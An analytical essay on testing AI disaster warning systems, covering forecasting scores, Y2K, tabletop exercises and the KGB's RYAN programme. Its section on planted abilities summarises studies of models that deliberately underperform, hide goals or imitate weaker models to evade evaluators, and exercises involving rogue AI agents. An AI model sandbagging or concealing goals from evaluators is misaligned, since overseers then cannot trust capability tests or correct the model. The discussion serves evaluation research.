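After alarming signs from Germany in the early 1930s, France intensified work on the fortifications of the Maginot Line. It had heeded the warning but prepared for the wrong attack, and in 1940 German forces went around the line through the Ardennes. An AI disaster could likewise lead to rules against the kind of disaster that just happened. The disaster that catches the public's attention may be a faked video that causes a stock market panic, and legislators would learn little from it about more serious risks.

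A usable warning may also never come. Leicht argues that if safeguards stop casual misuse, the first visible harm may come from a determined group that got around them, and it may be large. Better safeguards therefore make it harder to count on a small disaster coming first. Investigators might take months to discover that AI had helped with a cyberattack or an engineered disease, and by then public attention would have moved on.

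Suppose, with invented figures, that there is a 60% chance of a limited disaster before an irreparable one, a 50% chance that people trace it to AI while they still care, and a 40% chance that they then choose a useful response. A plan that needs all three has a 12% chance of working.

Leicht's claim that near misses have almost no political effect looks too strong after the summer of 2026. The intrusions did limited damage, yet OpenAI paused training, and a congressional subcommittee and a group of state attorneys general made demands of the company. But the developers had recorded what their agents did, so there was little doubt that AI was responsible. That would be harder to establish after an attack by a criminal gang, which would not publish its logs. Leicht also suspects that only the first shock will have much influence, because politicians will have taken sides before the second.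 He offers no evidence for this, but it is a further reason to prepare before the first one.

In *America Should Assume the Worst About AI*, Chorev and Predd (2025), who work at RAND, argue that officials should identify now the steps that would seem obvious after an AI crisis, including some that look infeasible today. They draw this lesson from crises such as the attacks of 11 September 2001 and Russia's invasion of Ukraine. Policymakers could foresee many of the forces behind these events but had mostly failed to plan for their hardest consequences.

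Governments can prepare for a shock and also act before one happens. Legislators can draft emergency powers with expiry dates, and agencies can agree who would investigate an incident. Leicht proposes investing in ways to find out whether AI contributed to a disaster. Much of that evidence would be in developers' records of how people and agents used their models, so any rule about keeping those records has to be in force before a disaster happens.

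## How can a warning system be tested before the feared event occurs?

A weather service can test its tornado warnings by comparing thousands of them with thousands of storms. Nobody can do this for warnings that an AI model will help someone start a pandemic, because there have been no such events. And if every warning were right and people always acted on it in time to prevent the event, every warning would look like a false alarm.

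### The year-2000 problem

Many older computer programs stored years as two digits, so they would read 2000 as 1900. In the late 1990s, experts warned that banks, power grids and hospitals could fail when 2000 began. Governments and companies spent hundreds of billions of dollars on checks and repairs. Little went wrong, and people still disagree about whether the repairs prevented a disaster or the danger was never that great.

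Programmers could show that the Y2K fault was real by copying a system, setting its clock forward and watching it fail. Repairs missed some faults. A ground station that processed images from American spy satellites stopped working for several hours, and a British laboratory's computer gave more than 150 pregnant women wrong screening results for Down's syndrome.

The best evidence that the Y2K threat was exaggerated is that countries such as Italy, Russia and South Korea prepared much less than the United States and also had few serious failures. If unrepaired programs could bring down a power grid, one might have expected it to happen there. But some of these countries relied less on computers, and those that started late could install software that suppliers had already repaired for other customers.

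The warning is hard to score because it combined several claims. The claim that old programs would misread the date was correct, and repairs averted many failures. It is doubtful that essential services would have collapsed, even without repairs. Checking every system, as advised, probably cost some organisations more than it saved.

An agency could have tested the value of repairs by picking 200 minor systems and repairing a random half. If 15 unrepaired systems and only one repaired system had failed, the repairs would have prevented about 14 failures per 100 systems. No one would have left power stations unrepaired for such a comparison, so the greatest fear would have remained untested. AI evaluators have an easier task in one respect, because they can test the same model with and without its safeguards in an isolated setting. As with the clock test, the result would show what could go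 wrong but not how much harm would follow.

### Scoring forecasts of smaller events

Forecasters can build a track record on lesser events that would probably precede a catastrophe, though not on catastrophes themselves. In *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the Forecasting Research Institute asks a panel about both. The questions cover the chance that AI directly causes a catastrophe that kills more than 10% of the world's population, as well as smaller harms, losses from cybercrime, and when a major government will restrict the release of an AI model.

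The Brier score is a common way to score such forecasts. It is the average, across all questions, of the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't), so lower is better. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25.

Suppose that four forecasters answer the same 20 questions and that four of the events happen.

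| Forecaster | Forecasts | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Always warns | 90% for all 20 | 0.65 |
| Discriminates | 70% for five events, of which three happen; 10% for the other 15, of which one happens | 0.11 |
| Quotes the base rate | 20% for all 20 | 0.16 |
| Never warns | 0% for all 20 | 0.20 |

The forecaster who always warns gets a penalty of 0.01 for each of the four events that happen and 0.81 for each of the 16 that don't. These penalties add up to 13, an average of 0.65 over the 20 cases. The penalties of the forecaster who discriminates add up to 2.2, an average of 0.11. If the two were ranked by hits alone, the forecaster who always warns would come first, with four out of four.

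A forecaster who quotes the base rate for every event is perfectly calibrated, meaning that events given a 20% chance happen 20% of the time. But these forecasts don't help anyone decide which events to prepare for, because they give every event the same chance. A good warning system needs to be calibrated and also able to tell likely events from unlikely ones.

The Brier score is a poor guide when the event is very rare. In the earlier example of 1,000 AI releases, ten of which cross a dangerous threshold, someone who uses the test well would give each flagged release about an 8% chance of crossing it and every other release about 0.1%. Those forecasts score 0.0092. Someone who ignores the test and always says 1% scores 0.0099, and someone who always says 0% scores 0.0100. These scores are almost the same, although acting on the test's alarms cut total costs from 500C to 158C. For rare dangers,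 evaluators should therefore also compare the costs of the decisions each set of forecasts would lead to.

### How well people have forecast AI progress

Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) includes a test that is already partly complete. Respondents forecast the longest time horizon any model would reach at an 80% success rate by the end of 2026. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April. The median forecast was 3.4 hours among AI experts, 3.5 among superforecasters (people with an outstanding record in forecasting contests) and 3 among the public. On 8 May METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, with a time horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes.

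The record had risen five-sixths of the way to the experts' median in under three weeks, with more than seven months left. Their figure implied that horizons would double about every seven months. Even at that pace, the next record would pass 3.4 hours about a month later, so their median is probably too low.

A single outcome above the experts' median forecasts wouldn't by itself show that they were badly calibrated, because outcomes should exceed well-calibrated forecasters' medians about half the time. This holds even if hundreds of experts answered the same question. A better test would use the range each person gave, since someone who put an 80% chance on a figure between 2 and 8 hours may have made no mistake.

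The survey's timing also makes the result harder to interpret. Anthropic had announced Mythos Preview before the survey opened, so part of the apparent leap was a delay in measurement, which an attentive forecaster could have allowed for. Respondents who answered in the last three days could have seen METR's result. Evaluators also dispute how to measure time horizons, so a question like this needs to specify the set of tasks and the scoring rules.

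An older tournament covers more questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports on predictions that 169 experts and superforecasters made in 2022, and 38 of the questions have now resolved. AI progress surprised nearly everyone. In July 2025, AI reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a result to which superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance and experts in the field 8.6%. Across that event and three AI benchmarks, superforecasters gave the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and experts 24.6%.

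If the four outcomes were independent, they would be about 65 times as probable on the experts' figures as on the superforecasters'. The experts' real advantage is much smaller because all four outcomes depended on how fast language models improved. Participants did not underestimate technology in general, since they expected cheaper green hydrogen and far more carbon capture than the world had by 2024.

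Individual forecasters also failed to beat two simple rules, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend. Many questions concerned unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that move slowly, which suits both rules. But a rule that assumes no change can score very well until the change a warning system is meant to detect, and it would never warn of that change.

Forecasts for 2025 were more accurate. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that the median forecast was mostly accurate on five benchmarks related to AI research. Epoch AI likens the participants to junior AI professionals who worry about the consequences of human-level AI, so they may have followed the field more closely than most people. According to AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, the same group underestimated the growth of AI companies'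 revenue and overestimated how much the public would care about AI. The last error matters for designing warnings because people can predict a capability correctly and still be wrong about whether anyone will respond.

Someone who predicts benchmark results well doesn't necessarily predict catastrophe well. In the 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between accuracy on the resolved questions and beliefs about the risk of extinction, so neither side of the debate over that risk can yet claim that a better record supports its view.

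Longer records have a different weakness when events are rare, because one outcome that could easily have gone the other way can change who looks like the better forecaster. *Long range subjective probability* scored forecasts that people made in 1988 and 1997 about events up to 25 years ahead. Specialists did better than generalists on the spread of nuclear weapons, but not on changes to national borders. The researchers then recalculated the scores for alternative histories. The specialists' advantage would have been larger if Iran had obtained a nuclear weapon before 2022, and would have vanished if there had been a nuclear war.

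Sarma and colleagues count the lack of forecasts whose outcomes are known among the main weaknesses of AI forecasting. They want institutions independent of the AI companies to compare influential models of AI progress with what happens. Surveys that ask for short-term forecasts would give results soonest.

### Lead time and old data

A developer can check whether its warnings come early enough without waiting for a dangerous model. It can send staff an unannounced test alert and time each step. Suppose they need two weeks to confirm a result, three to agree on a response and ten to install safeguards. An alert must then come at least 15 weeks before release. If the last three alerts came 20, 16 and 9 weeks before release, the third came too late, whether or not the danger was real.

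Evaluators can also give analysts only the data available on an earlier date and ask whether they would have raised an alarm. In the AI Security Institute's 32-step network attack, for example, an alert set to trigger once a model completed half the steps on average would have gone off for Claude Opus 4.6, about two months before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview.

It is easy to find a rule that works once you know the outcome. If the threshold had been 20 steps instead of 16, the first alert would have come with Mythos Preview itself. A fair replay fixes the rule on one set of tests and then applies it to others that the rule's designers haven't seen. These should include tests where no leap followed, so that the replay can also count false alarms.

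Hindsight can also enter through the data. To limit this, researchers who test AI forecasting programs save tens of thousands of web pages when they write a question and let the program search only those. This works only for programs that finished training before the event, since a newer one may already have learned the answer. Human analysts can't forget an answer they already know, so it helps to remove names and dates or to use people who never followed the case.

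### Finding an ability that someone has planted

Researchers can estimate how often tests miss an ability by hiding a harmless one in a model and seeing whether others can find it.

In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024), Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues trained models to perform well only when a prompt contained a password, and otherwise to imitate a much weaker model. Further training on a few high-quality examples often fully restored the models' performance without the password. The method was less reliable without good examples, a serious limitation if a model's hidden skill exceeds that of anyone who could write them.

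In 2025 Anthropic ran a similar test with a hidden goal instead of a hidden ability. Three of four teams discovered the goal. The team that failed could only send the model questions and read its answers. Four teams are too few to estimate the detection rate precisely, since the 95% interval around the observed 75% runs from about 19% to 99%.

The AI Security Institute reported a less encouraging result in December 2025. One team prepared five models, some of which deliberately underperformed, and a second team couldn't reliably identify which ones did. Methods that examined only the models' outputs mostly failed, because the underperforming models convincingly imitated weaker ones. Training on a single correct example brought out the hidden performance, but it sometimes improved the honest models too, so an improvement didn't prove that a model had deliberately underperformed.

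These tests can supply the detection rate that the Bayesian calculations need if they include honest models to measure false alarms and enough models with planted abilities to make the rate precise. Evaluators who find all ten of ten planted abilities can be 95% confident only that their true detection rate is above about 74%. That rate also may not hold for a model that learned to hide an ability during ordinary training.

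### Rehearsing the decision

Exercises test whether the people who receive a warning can agree on what to do. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four two-hour exercises that RAND ran with about 50 people, 17 of them current or former government officials. Participants played the US President's senior security advisers. In the scenario, a cyberattack on vehicles, robots and infrastructure had killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knew who was responsible.

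Participants' preferred response depended on whom they blamed. If China had launched the attack, they saw it as an act of war and wanted to deter Chinese moves elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait. If a rogue AI agent had launched it, they wanted China's rapid help to lock down networks. They couldn't do both, but they found some steps that made sense in either case, including strengthening defences for critical infrastructure and isolating data centres that might be compromised. When they learned in the second half that uncontrolled AI agents were responsible, many doubted that the government could respond effectively, and participants found that it had no detailed plan.

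Other exercises showed how much depends on technical judgements that officials are poorly equipped to make. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes six runs of an exercise in which an American company claimed to have built human-level AI and asked for government support. Participants had to decide whether to believe such claims, and their advice varied with how much time they thought they had. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) describes ten exercises about an AI-designed virus, in which the 119 participants ranked better biological surveillance and early warning as the most urgent need.

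The Institute for Security and Technology's *Responding to the Unknown* (2025) describes the first of the institute's 2025 exercises on losing control of AI, which was built around ambiguous intelligence. One participant said afterwards that there was "no plan, no manual" for such events. The institute later concluded from two exercises that policymakers understood the consequences of losing control much less than AI researchers did. This fits RAND's findings, but the account of the exercise contains only impressions, without measurements, and the organisers had set out to test whether such a gap existed.

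None of these exercises tests the cry-wolf effect, because each one simulated a real crisis. People who have set aside two hours for a simulation don't expect a false alarm. An exercise could test the effect by sending the same officials six alerts over several months, only one of them serious, and recording how quickly they responded to each. The organisers could randomly choose who received a probability and who was told only that the danger couldn't be ruled out.

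### RYAN and the indicators that always fired

In 1981 the KGB, the Soviet security and intelligence service, began RYAN, a programme to detect preparations for a surprise nuclear attack by the West. The name came from the Russian words for a nuclear missile attack. The head of the KGB, Yuri Andropov, feared that the United States was planning a first strike. His officers abroad received lists of signs to look for, such as lights on late at night in government buildings and unusual efforts to collect blood. Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who secretly worked for Britain, later said that Moscow required officers to report alarming signs, so they reported ones they didn't believe. Moscow then took the reports as confirmation.

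Officials work late for many reasons, so some of these signs would appear in any month. Suppose a list has 20 independent signs, each with a 10% chance of appearing in an ordinary month and a 30% chance before an attack. In an ordinary month, about two will appear. Each is three times as likely before an attack, so an analyst who receives only those two reports will conclude that the evidence favours an attack by 9 to 1. But the other 18 signs did not appear, and each absence is more likely in an ordinary month (90%) than before an attack (70%). With all 20 included, the evidence is about 10 to 1 against an attack.

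In November 1983 NATO rehearsed the release of nuclear weapons in an exercise called Able Archer, which resembled what RYAN's officers were looking for. Historians still disagree about how much the exercise alarmed Soviet leaders. The United States had its own secret list of indicators for the Warsaw Pact, the Soviet-led alliance, but has released too little for outsiders to judge whether that list was any better than RYAN's.

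American analysts made a related mistake about Iraq. Langan Riekhof and Lin recall that in 2002 the analysts judged that Iraq was continuing its programmes to build weapons of mass destruction, partly because Saddam Hussein had a history of deception and of obstructing inspectors. After the invasion, American forces found no such programmes. Someone who expects deception can take even an inspection that finds nothing as a sign of successful hiding.

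The KGB could have tested its list of warning signs by applying it to past NATO exercises, or to Soviet ministries in peacetime, and counting how many appeared. AI evaluators can apply their indicators to old models that years of use have shown to be fairly harmless. They should also ask someone who doubts the danger to add signs that would count against it. All seven of the Institute for Security and Technology's indicators for loss of control point towards danger. A sign against danger might be a new model reporting its mistakes on tasks where earlier models hid them.

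### What evaluators should record

All of these checks depend on records that evaluators make at the time. Here is an invented example of a useful one.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Prediction | On 1 March, a 40% chance that the next model will complete the practice network attack by 1 September |
| Evidence | The current model averages half the steps over ten runs with a stated harness and token budget; one of four analysts puts the chance at only 15% |
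| Threshold | Restrict access if the chance is 20% or more; delay release if it is 60% or more |
| Decision | On 5 March the director restricted access and rejected a delay, with reasons |
| Later outcome | On 14 July the model completed the attack in two of ten runs; there was no known misuse, but access was still restricted |

The prediction can be given a Brier score, and the dates show the lead time. Others can replay the decision from the evidence, provided nobody adds to that entry later. The threshold and the decision show whether the director followed the rule or made an exception. The last entry records what the model could do separately from whether anyone misused it, and may have to stay marked "unresolved" for years.

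Someone other than the warner should keep the records, since the warner has an interest in what they show. Evaluators should also complete a record for every model that sets off no alarm, because otherwise nobody will be able to count the dangerous jumps that the system missed.
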